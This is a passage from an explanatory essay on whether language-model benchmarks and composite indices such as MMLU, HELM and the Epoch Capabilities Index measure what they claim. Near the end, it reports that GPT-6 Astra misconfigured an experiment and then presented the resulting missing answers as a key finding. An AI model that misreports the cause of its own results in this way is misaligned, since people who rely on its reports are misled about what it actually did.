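The figure also depends on which other models are compared. Suppose Model A beats Model B on two of three scenarios. With no other models, A's mean win rate is 67% and B's is 33%. B's developer then enters two weaker versions of B, which finish just behind B on every scenario and so also beat A on the scenario B won.

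Model A: (100% + 100% + 0%) / 3 = 67%

Model B: (67% + 67% + 100%) / 3 = 78%

B now ranks above A, although neither model has changed. A mean win rate therefore measures how a model compares with a particular group of models, not how well it handles language.

Later versions of HELM moved towards fewer tests and broader wording. In December 2023, Liang, Mai and colleagues introduced *HELM Lite*, a "lightweight benchmark for evaluating the general capabilities of language models". *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) lists HELM Lite's ten scenarios, which include medical exam questions, legal problems, translation and school mathematics. The selection is varied, but Raji and colleagues objected to phrases like "general capabilities".

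Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) describes the adaptive testing that CRFM added that year to reduce costs. The method uses the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the question's difficulty and the system's ability. The software estimates the difficulties in advance and then picks questions that suit the system it is testing. In the Rasch model, a question's information about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer. A question with a 50% chance gives 0.25, and one with a 95% chance gives about 0.05, so a few well-chosen questions can replace many easy ones. The saving depends on all the questions measuring the same ability, an assumption that critics of general benchmarks would want tested.

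Liang and colleagues hoped HELM would be a "living benchmark". But it entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's software documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Volunteers now maintain the code, and CRFM plans no new evaluations for the official leaderboards, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*.

### How 445 papers built their benchmarks

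*Measuring what Matters*, published in November 2025, examined ordinary practice, whereas HELM shows what a large team could do. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for the three machine learning conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers.

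OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then screened these papers, removing those that did not test what language models can do, reported no results from a benchmark, or needed audio or video. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

One expert answered questions about each paper's definition, task, metric and claims, and a second person sorted the answers into standard categories. Two experts separately coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, so small differences between the percentages below mean little.

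| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to test | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Chose test items only by convenience | 12.3% |
| Chose test items partly by convenience | 27.0% |
| Compared its results with a benchmark for a similar ability | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

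Bean and colleagues report that 47.8% of the definitions are contested, as with "harmlessness", though the counts in their appendix (225 contested and 203 widely agreed) suggest slightly more than half. Contested definitions would not settle a disagreement about what a score means. For these terms, Bean and colleagues suggest also stating what the term excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

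The paper uses AIME, an American mathematics competition, to show why convenience matters. AIME does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made from AIME questions would be a poor guide to how models handle larger numbers, which are difficult for them.

The experts also judged whether each paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition, and the appendix records 435 answers of "yes" and 18 of "no". This standard was easy to meet, so the result is weak evidence that benchmark makers avoid overclaiming. About 70% of the papers set out to measure a general capability, such as reasoning, rather than a specific application. A claim about reasoning stays within a definition of reasoning whether or not the test items support it. The count also leaves out the later papers and press releases that quote the scores, where Bender thought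 much of the exaggeration happened.

The review covers only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It also relies on what authors reported, and some may have checked validity without writing about it, while others may have defended a poor test at length.

### The recommendations, and how they apply to GSM8K

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with its own checklist:

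1. Define the ability, state what the test leaves out, and measure any component abilities separately.
2. Measure only that ability, and control for others that affect the score, such as following a strict answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, preferably by random or stratified sampling.
4. If the benchmark reuses older data, explain the strengths and weaknesses of those data.
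5. Prepare for contamination, which occurs when test items end up in a model's training data.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty of the scores, and use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, and check whether they come from the ability in question or from something else.
8. Justify the choice of task and metric, and discuss the benchmark's limits.

Bean and colleagues try the list on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On the first point, GSM8K's makers did quite well, describing the problems clearly and attributing their difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. But the benchmark gives one score for both, so a model that misreads the problems could get the same score as one that reads them well and reasons badly. Bean and colleagues recommend labelling how much of each skill every problem requires.

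The second recommendation concerns arithmetic, a separate skill from reading and reasoning. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator, but the benchmark does not require one, so two published scores may differ only because one model had a calculator. Bean and colleagues propose accepting a mathematical expression as the answer. A model could then write "3 × 48 + 17", and the scoring program would calculate the result.

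Contamination is a more serious problem for GSM8K. When other researchers wrote new questions of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them, probably because the old questions had entered their training data. GSM8K's makers could have kept some items secret and added a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps developers find a test in their training data and remove it.

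Bean and colleagues find several faults in GSM8K but conclude that it is generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions, a claim narrow enough for the evidence to support. They ask for more clarity when people extend the interpretation from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

### Whether practice has changed since 2021

Most of the papers Bean and colleagues found are recent. Only 14 of the 2,189 in their first search date from 2018 or 2019, so few can have been written before the criticisms of GLUE and SQuAD appeared.

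An earlier review, *Are We Learning Yet?* by Liao, Taori, Raji and a colleague (2021), collected criticisms from 107 survey papers in fields such as language processing, computer vision and recommender systems. The complaints were surprisingly similar across fields, and the review divided them into two groups. Problems of internal validity affect the result on a single test, for example when researchers compare a new method with a badly tuned old one or reuse a test set too often. Problems of external validity affect whether progress on one test carries over to related ones. Scale AI's *NeurIPS* (2022), a notice for a talk about the study, warns that several years of reported progress in some fields may be misstated.

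The two reviews cannot establish a trend because Liao and colleagues gathered complaints across machine learning, while Bean and colleagues counted practices in papers about language models. Nobody has applied the same questions to benchmark papers from before 2021, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 53.4% of papers that gave evidence of validity.

Both kinds of problem are still common, however. Only 16.0% of the papers in the later review used statistical methods to compare results, which is a matter of internal validity. About a third compared their results with a similar benchmark, which is the simplest way to begin checking external validity. HELM's standard tests were an improvement, and authors can now find detailed advice on validity, but the review suggests that most follow only part of it.

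### What official guidance asks

Some of this advice now comes from governments. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which once refereed DARPA's translation tests, has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation that studies how to evaluate AI systems. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, on the centre's blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that claims about abilities often do not match what a benchmark measures. Their example is a claim about "mathematical reasoning" that rests on accuracy on mathematics problems. They also say that people generalise some results beyond the test setting without justification.

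In January 2026 the centre published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. Under the guide, as summarised in Smith's (2026) *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should record what they want to measure and whether each benchmark measures it directly or only serves as a proxy. When reporting results, they should state the uncertainty, qualify their claims, and avoid generalising beyond the benchmark's intended scope.

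A second NIST document, AI 800-3, makes part of this advice precise. NIST's *New Report* explained in February 2026 that evaluators often give one accuracy figure without making clear whether it describes the test's fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) or the larger population of similar questions (generalised accuracy). Freiesleben and Zezulka draw the same distinction in terms of empirical and expected error.

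Generalised accuracy has a wider margin of error than accuracy on the benchmark itself, because the estimate also depends on which questions happened to be in the test. So two models can differ clearly on the benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to tell which would do better on new questions. NIST found such pairs among 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions.

Even generalised accuracy covers only questions like those in the test. A precise estimate for GPQA-Diamond would not measure scientific ability, because a scientist also has to decide which questions to ask.

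NIST is also cautious about its own tests. In 2026 it set up a programme that runs developers' models on hidden data, initially for quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* tells readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, but says some generalisation may become possible once the programme has many more datasets.

International guidance followed in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the work of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, because the definition limits the claims the results can support. Several lines repeat the checklist by Bean and colleagues almost word for word, including the instruction to "acknowledge any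 excluded aspects". But the document explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results, so it gives little help with wording a claim about a score.

According to the same document, the European Union has a firmer rule. The safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

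People who responded to NIST's January draft wanted it to go further. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, applied the draft guidance to language models that recommend homes to buyers. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other groups signed, reports that the most important decisions were the early ones about what to measure. An evaluation could follow the later steps carefully and still miss racial steering, which means directing buyers to different areas because of their race.

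Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) concerns a different kind of overclaim. It reports that when 14 leading models were tested as agents, the same agent often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next. A model that succeeds 70% of the time might always fail on the same 30% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task. A company can plan around the first kind of failure much more easily. The comment recommends that evaluators run each task several times and say whether a claim assumes that a person will check the work.

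### What the reforms cost

These methods take money and computing time. HELM's first round involved 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario, and its core scenarios covered only English. The team paid $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. Running everything five times, as the Princeton researchers did with their tasks, would have raised the fees to about $190,000 and the processor time to nearly 100,000 hours.

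Some reforms save money, since a small random sample can support a better claim than a large convenience sample. Others, such as having people read the raw output, have no cheap substitute. NFHA scored its housing test automatically, but the scoring missed invented information and faulty prompts that people found by reading the output. Bean and colleagues accept that confidence intervals will sometimes be too expensive. They ask authors to publish the checklist as an appendix and explain each item they skip, which costs very little.

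Careful evaluations can also be harder to compare. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, Liang and colleagues found that Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% when each answer appeared in a separate prompt. When all the answers appeared together, after five worked examples, it scored 30.2%, close to the score expected from guessing. Other models did best with a different method. A single format therefore favours some models, but if each developer picks its own, nobody can tell how much of a lead comes from the model rather than the format.

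Google's announcement of its Gemini models shows the second problem. It reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, using an elaborate prompting method. It compared this with a GPT-4 score from ordinary prompting with five examples. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) points out that Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with ordinary prompting. CRFM responded with a leaderboard that tests every model the same way.

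The international guidance offers a reasonable compromise. Evaluators should always score answers by the same rules, but they may adapt the prompts to find the best each model can do. Readers then need to know whether the aim was to compare models on the same prompts or to find each model's best performance.

The problem is worse for tests made for one organisation. In August 2026 NIST published a draft framework, AI 200-2, to help organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests". This is close to what Raji and colleagues asked for. But if one hospital tests a system on its appointment letters and another tests a rival system on discharge notes, the two scores cannot show which system is better unless the tests share at least some items.

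Researchers also have little to gain from a narrow claim. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) observes that AI researchers value work on data less than work on theory and models. It calls for a separate discipline of "model metrology", in which benchmark design would count as a first-class contribution, which it expects to require substantial social change. For now, a paper on measuring reasoning is likely to interest more people than one on measuring performance on a particular set of school problems.

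A buyer such as a hospital or a housing agency, by contrast, needs to know how a system will do on its own work. But it may lack the money or staff to build a test, and a developer has little reason to build one for a single customer. NFHA therefore asks NIST to put its own resources into public benchmarks for housing, lending, health care and other fields where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

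## MMLU and composite indices: whether a general score can be valid

After SuperGLUE, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) became the benchmark whose scores developers most often quoted for new language models. Dan Hendrycks and six colleagues released it in 2020. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and virology. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

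Students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, a test for graduate school applicants. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure what a model had already learned from reading large amounts of text, so they supplied only five worked examples per subject. RoBERTa had probably learned the habits of MNLI's writers, but a model could hardly learn those of MMLU's writers from so few examples.

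In one physics question, a dropped ball accelerates downward at 9.8 metres per second squared, and the test-taker must give the acceleration of a ball just after someone has thrown it downward. The answer is still 9.8, because only gravity acts on the ball once it has left the hand. Someone could understand every word of this question and still get it wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on MMLU requires "extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability", which describes the test much better than its name does. Later users made broader claims. In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra, which had scored 90.04% with elaborate prompting, was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. The expert score of 89.8% was an estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues, based on top candidates' marks in the real exams where they could find them and on educated guesses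 elsewhere. No group of experts had taken the test. The people who took it for their paper were crowdworkers without special training, who scored 34.5%.

MMLU also contains errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues rechecked a sample of its questions and estimated that 6.49% of all its questions have errors, such as a wrong answer in the key or two right answers. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A system that answered every sound question correctly and guessed on the faulty ones would score about 95%.

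GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. Leading models passed 90% in 2024 and have since clustered in the low 90s, so the benchmark can no longer separate them.

### The 2021 charges applied to MMLU

The objections that Raji and colleagues made to GLUE mostly apply to MMLU as well. Its 57 subjects depend on which exams had questions free online, though the list looks like a curriculum. The weight of each subject is also accidental, with no theory of understanding to justify it. Professional law supplies 1,534 of the 14,042 test questions, so it makes up 11% of the score if every question counts equally and less than 2% if every subject does.

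MMLU also mixes language with knowledge more thoroughly than GLUE did. A model that fails the question about the ball may have misread it or may not know the relevant physics, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. The questions are also skewed towards the West. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 28% of them require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that 84.9% of the questions that require geographical knowledge concern North America or Europe.

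A high MMLU score still supports the claim that a model can answer exam questions of this type, in English, across many academic subjects. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar reading of GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* When his host brought up the common inference that a model with a high score can do science at the level of a PhD, Burnham answered that he was "pretty sure" such models could at least answer other questions like those in the test.

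### The case for a common factor

Someone who accepts every criticism of MMLU can still defend a general score, because language models' results on many benchmarks are correlated. A model that beats another at school mathematics will usually beat it at law questions and pronoun puzzles too. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman similarly found that schoolchildren who did well in classics also tended to do well in mathematics and at telling musical notes apart. He proposed that one general ability contributed to all the marks. Statisticians use the term "common factor" for a quantity that accounts for what many scores share.

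Defenders of general scores accept that every dataset is finite and peculiar. One test has a bad answer key for virology, another has leaked into the training data, and a third favours models that write short answers. But they argue that these peculiarities differ from test to test, so combining many results should tend to cancel them out and leave what the tests have in common. Similarly, an exam with a hundred questions can be good evidence of what a pupil knows, even though any single question is poor evidence.

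Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues for combining benchmarks, using mathematics as an example. People want to know whether a system can do mathematics, and they care little about any particular test. One flawed benchmark would not be enough to find out, but many are presented as measures of mathematical reasoning, and by the law of large numbers, combining their scores should give a better estimate than any single score.

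A common factor also at least partly avoids the complaint that no theory guided the choice of tasks, because its defender can point to evidence instead. If the factor predicts how models will do on tests that weren't used to calculate it, then it has captured something that extends beyond the original datasets. Raji and colleagues showed that a single benchmark's name does not establish generality, but this does not rule out that thirty or forty benchmarks together can provide evidence of it.

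The weak point is the assumption that the peculiarities differ. Suppose each test score is off by about 10 points for reasons of its own, and all the tests share a further distortion of about 6 points, perhaps because they all use short questions with answers that a program can check. If the two kinds of error are independent, the typical error of an average over k tests is:

typical error = √(6² + 10²/k)

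This is 11.7 points with one test, 6.3 with 25 and 6.1 with 100. More tests of the same kind will never bring it below 6.

### The Rosetta Stone model

A plain average has another problem, which is that developers rarely run their models on the same tests. Old models scored close to zero on today's hard benchmarks, and new ones score close to 100% on old benchmarks, so few single tests can compare models released years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put models and benchmarks on one scale with this formula:

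score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here m is a model and b a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability and D_b the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard items. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The formula is nearly the same as the one in item response theory, but with a whole benchmark in place of a single test item.

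Only the scores are known, so a computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a large set of puzzles modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

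The table uses three of their estimated capabilities. The WinoGrande column follows from the formula, and the harder benchmark is invented, with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 3.

| Model | Capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 18% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 93% | 84% |

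For GPT-5 on the harder benchmark, the formula gives σ(3 × (2.65 − 2.1)) = σ(1.65) = 0.84. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are only 10 points apart on WinoGrande, which is easy for both, but 66 points apart on the harder benchmark. The formula can also be used to compare models that have no benchmark in common. If another model had taken only the harder benchmark and scored 50%, its capability would be 2.1, and its predicted score on WinoGrande would be 89%.

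Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including MMLU. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they would have overlapped too little with the others. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated, rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is a composite index, a single number computed from a system's scores on many benchmarks.

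### How well one number fits

The fitted formula, which gives each model a single number, accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These percentages describe scores of the kind the formula was fitted to, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction about something new.

Ho and colleagues also used the index to predict how long a task a model can complete, which the evaluation group METR estimates by the time the task would take a person. They fitted a simple relationship between capability and the logarithm of this "time horizon" to about 60% of the models in METR's data, then used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Six of those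 benchmarks beat the index, but each had at most 13 models to compare, and a close fit is much easier to get with so few.

This is the paper's best evidence that a composite index captures something beyond its component benchmarks. It would be stronger if the analysis controlled for release date. Later models have higher index values and longer time horizons, and any two quantities that both grow from year to year will correlate strongly. The number of benchmarks on which developers have published scores has also grown, so it would correlate with time horizons too, although it isn't an ability. A harder test would compare models released within the same few months and check whether those with higher index values also had longer time horizons.

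The formula fitted some benchmarks poorly. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. The formula assumes that a single number can capture what a model can do, which they say is "of course not the case". They chose this assumption because it was simple and they wanted to see whether it would be informative.

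A later example from Epoch AI shows that a single overall score can hide differences between domains. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra an overall index value of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a value of 164. On the software engineering version of the index, Fable leads with 167 to Astra's 164, so either developer could truthfully advertise the better model by choosing which index to quote.

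### Whether the factor is just model size

Ho and colleagues left model size and training compute out of their formula so that the results would not depend on assumptions about either. Kearns argues that leaving size out can make the result hard to interpret, because size predicts a language model's scores so well that a common factor may end up measuring size.

The thesis compares three kinds of statistical model. Latent factor models come from psychology and explain scores as the result of a few unobserved abilities plus measurement error. They don't include a language model's size, which has no equivalent in the people they were developed to study. Observational scaling laws come from computer science. They compress many scores into a few summary numbers and use those numbers in place of size to predict results on other tasks. They don't account for measurement error, so a leaked test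 or a faulty answer key can affect the estimates of ability.

Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, combines the two. In outline:

capability = effect of size + whatever size does not explain

score = weight of the capability in this test × capability + measurement error

Kearns fitted all three to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, using tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning problems. The latent factor model produced one dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for the size of the language models. The structured model removed that factor and fitted the data better on measures that penalise needless complexity. It also predicted scores on tests outside the fitted data more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

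If a school gave reading, arithmetic and long jump tests to all its pupils aged 6 to 16, the results would all correlate, and the common factor would mostly be age. Older pupils read better, so the factor would predict well who could read a newspaper. But it would not measure reading, and it would not help teachers find the ten-year-olds who were struggling to read.

A partial correlation shows how much of the agreement between two tests would remain among models of equal size. If r_AB is the correlation between tests A and B, and r_AS and r_BS are their correlations with size, it is:

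partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AS × r_BS) / √((1 − r_AS²) × (1 − r_BS²))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two tests correlate at 0.80 and each correlates with model size at 0.85. The partial correlation between the tests, controlling for size, is (0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²), or about 0.28. Most of the apparent shared ability would then be a shared dependence on size. Real tests might keep much more of their correlation.

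Kearns's result is compatible with a real general ability. Larger models may well score higher because they have more of it, in which case a factor that follows size would also follow the ability. But researchers cannot tell from the scores alone whether models have one general ability or many separate abilities that all improve with size. It is also uncertain how far the finding applies to the Epoch index. The OpenLLM Leaderboard covers models with published sizes across a very wide range, while the index includes leading commercial models whose sizes are mostly secret. Among those models, the common factor could instead reflect something else, such as the amount of training or the effort a company puts into doing well on benchmarks.

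### Correlation without a general ability

Psychologists have argued since Spearman's time about what a common factor proves. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests could all correlate even if no general ability existed. He imagined a mind with many small, unrelated abilities and supposed that each test used some of them. Any two tests would share a few abilities, and that alone would make their scores rise and fall together.

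Tests can correlate strongly just because they draw on some of the same abilities. Suppose there are 100 small abilities, all independent and equally important, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share 36 on average (60% of 60), so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. A statistician who analysed many such tests would find a strong common factor, even though nothing in the mind corresponded to it.

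For language models, a few hundred techniques might take the place of Thomson's small abilities, such as recalling a definition, keeping track of a name, eliminating an absurd option, or following the usual layout of an exam question. Only some of these are part of understanding. Multiple-choice tests of law and medicine share the techniques for handling that format, so a factor calculated from both would include them.

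Correlation among tests does not show what they measure. A general ability, a shared dependence on model size and Thomson's overlapping techniques could each explain why Desai and colleagues found such similar rankings on benchmarks for different abilities. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change one possible cause while holding the others constant, for example by comparing models of the same size or changing the question format.

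The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. If every developer trains for language, mathematics and code together, scores in all three will rise together even if the abilities are largely unrelated. A company that trained only for mathematics could produce a model that scored high in mathematics but low in language and code, and the common factor would describe that model badly.

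### Epoch AI's test on its own work

One way to change the format is to test models on real jobs. Epoch AI, which runs the index, has tried giving leading models the work its own staff do. It published results from this project, the Epoch Automation Reports, in October and November 2026.

In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account, and roughly the background information a new employee would have. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

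In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch's staff scored the models' work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%, meaning their work met 65% of those requirements. Hong and colleagues say that only 100% would justify handing the task to a machine. They warn against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

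One failure involved judgement that few benchmarks require. In a small experiment on other AI models, Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models instead of recognising that its own set-up was at fault. Fable, asked for a chart in Epoch's style, included too much information, although it had many good examples to follow. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

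The November round compared newer versions. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Ranking at the top of the index therefore does not mean that a model can do this work to a professional standard. The index compares models with one another, rather than against a standard for any job.

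Comparisons between models on such tasks are less certain, because the 11 tasks of the October round are a small sample. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% margin of error on the average difference is then:

2.23 × 25 / √11 ≈ 17 points

The multiplier 2.23 is the usual one for a sample of 11. Under these assumptions, the October tie between Fable 5.1 and Astra would be compatible with a real difference of up to 17 points in either direction on this kind of work. If the difference varied less between tasks, that range would be narrower.

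Before the October results, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. That was reasonable for a test meant to find what remains to be automated, but it means that the universal failure is partly a result of task selection, as was the gap between BERT and people when SuperGLUE appeared.

In November the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, another test of professional work, with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects advanced AI to have the most impact and left out others, such as government and real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but describes it as bad at software engineering, and describes Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. Neither GDPx nor Epoch's test measures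 "real work" in general, because each covers only the fields its makers chose. Epoch's results are good evidence about work like Epoch's, so they are useful to a research group deciding whether to use one of these models.

### Ranking, prediction and ability

People use a general score to rank models, to predict how they will do on new tasks, and to credit them with an ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka provide a way to tell these uses apart. They write the general form of an inference from a benchmark as:

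M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, I for the conclusion, and ∧ for "and". The scores alone never imply the conclusion, and bolder conclusions need more assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence.

Each of the three steps they distinguish for ImageNet corresponds to one kind of inference. A generalization inference goes from a score to new items from the same source, and it can also support a ranking of models on such items. Researchers can relax its sampling conditions somewhat. For instance, limited reuse of the test items widens the margin of error without necessarily ruining the test.

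An extrapolation inference extends the result to similar problems. A conceptualization inference extends it further, to the broader concept, and requires an argument that the measured problem represents that concept well.

When one model scores far above another on a composite index, as GPT-5 does above GPT-4, it is safe to say that it does better on most of the index's benchmarks. The ranking strictly applies only to tests like those, because the 38 benchmarks are not a random sample of all possible tests. Small differences in score mean little. Ho and colleagues found their top ten models within about 0.2 units of each other, less than half the yearly progress of the leading models. Scores also change as new results are added. Lee's figures for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were 166 and 164, and Mantell and Stewart's in October were 169 and 166.

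The evidence that the index predicts performance on other tasks is good when models differ widely in ability, but poor when they are close. The index predicted time horizons well for models spanning several years of progress. In Epoch's October round, too, models that anyone can download, which generally trail the leaders, struggled even with well-defined tasks. But Astra, which led Fable 5.1 by three points on the index that month, tied with it on Epoch's 11 tasks, though so small a test could easily miss a small difference. Someone choosing between two leading models needs results from the intended task, and the index can at most help them decide which models to try.

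Crediting a model with an ability is harder, because it requires evidence about what the common factor is. A close fit or a successful prediction does not supply that evidence, since a factor that represented model size would also predict new scores very well, just as a child's age predicts reading scores. The Epoch index also combines pronoun puzzles with research mathematics and software repair. Even if it measures a real general ability, that ability is broader than understanding text, and a model could move up the index by improving at mathematics alone.

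Kearns's structured model suggests what better evidence might look like. After researchers account for the size of the language models, scores on independently made reading tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on mathematics tests. If they did, and the correlation held when the test format changed, researchers would have grounds for saying these models have a reading ability. They would still have to specify what kind of reading the tests covered.

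The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has added human scores to the Rosetta Stone scale, so a model can reach a level called "Domain Expert". The lab says this level means that a model matches or exceeds the accuracy of experts, who had limited time, on particular sets of closed-ended questions. The label can easily be misread as meaning that the model is as good as an expert. In the next version, the lab hopes to add separate scales for other kinds of difficulty, including the messiness of real work, so that readers are less likely to mistake a high position on one scale for general expertise.
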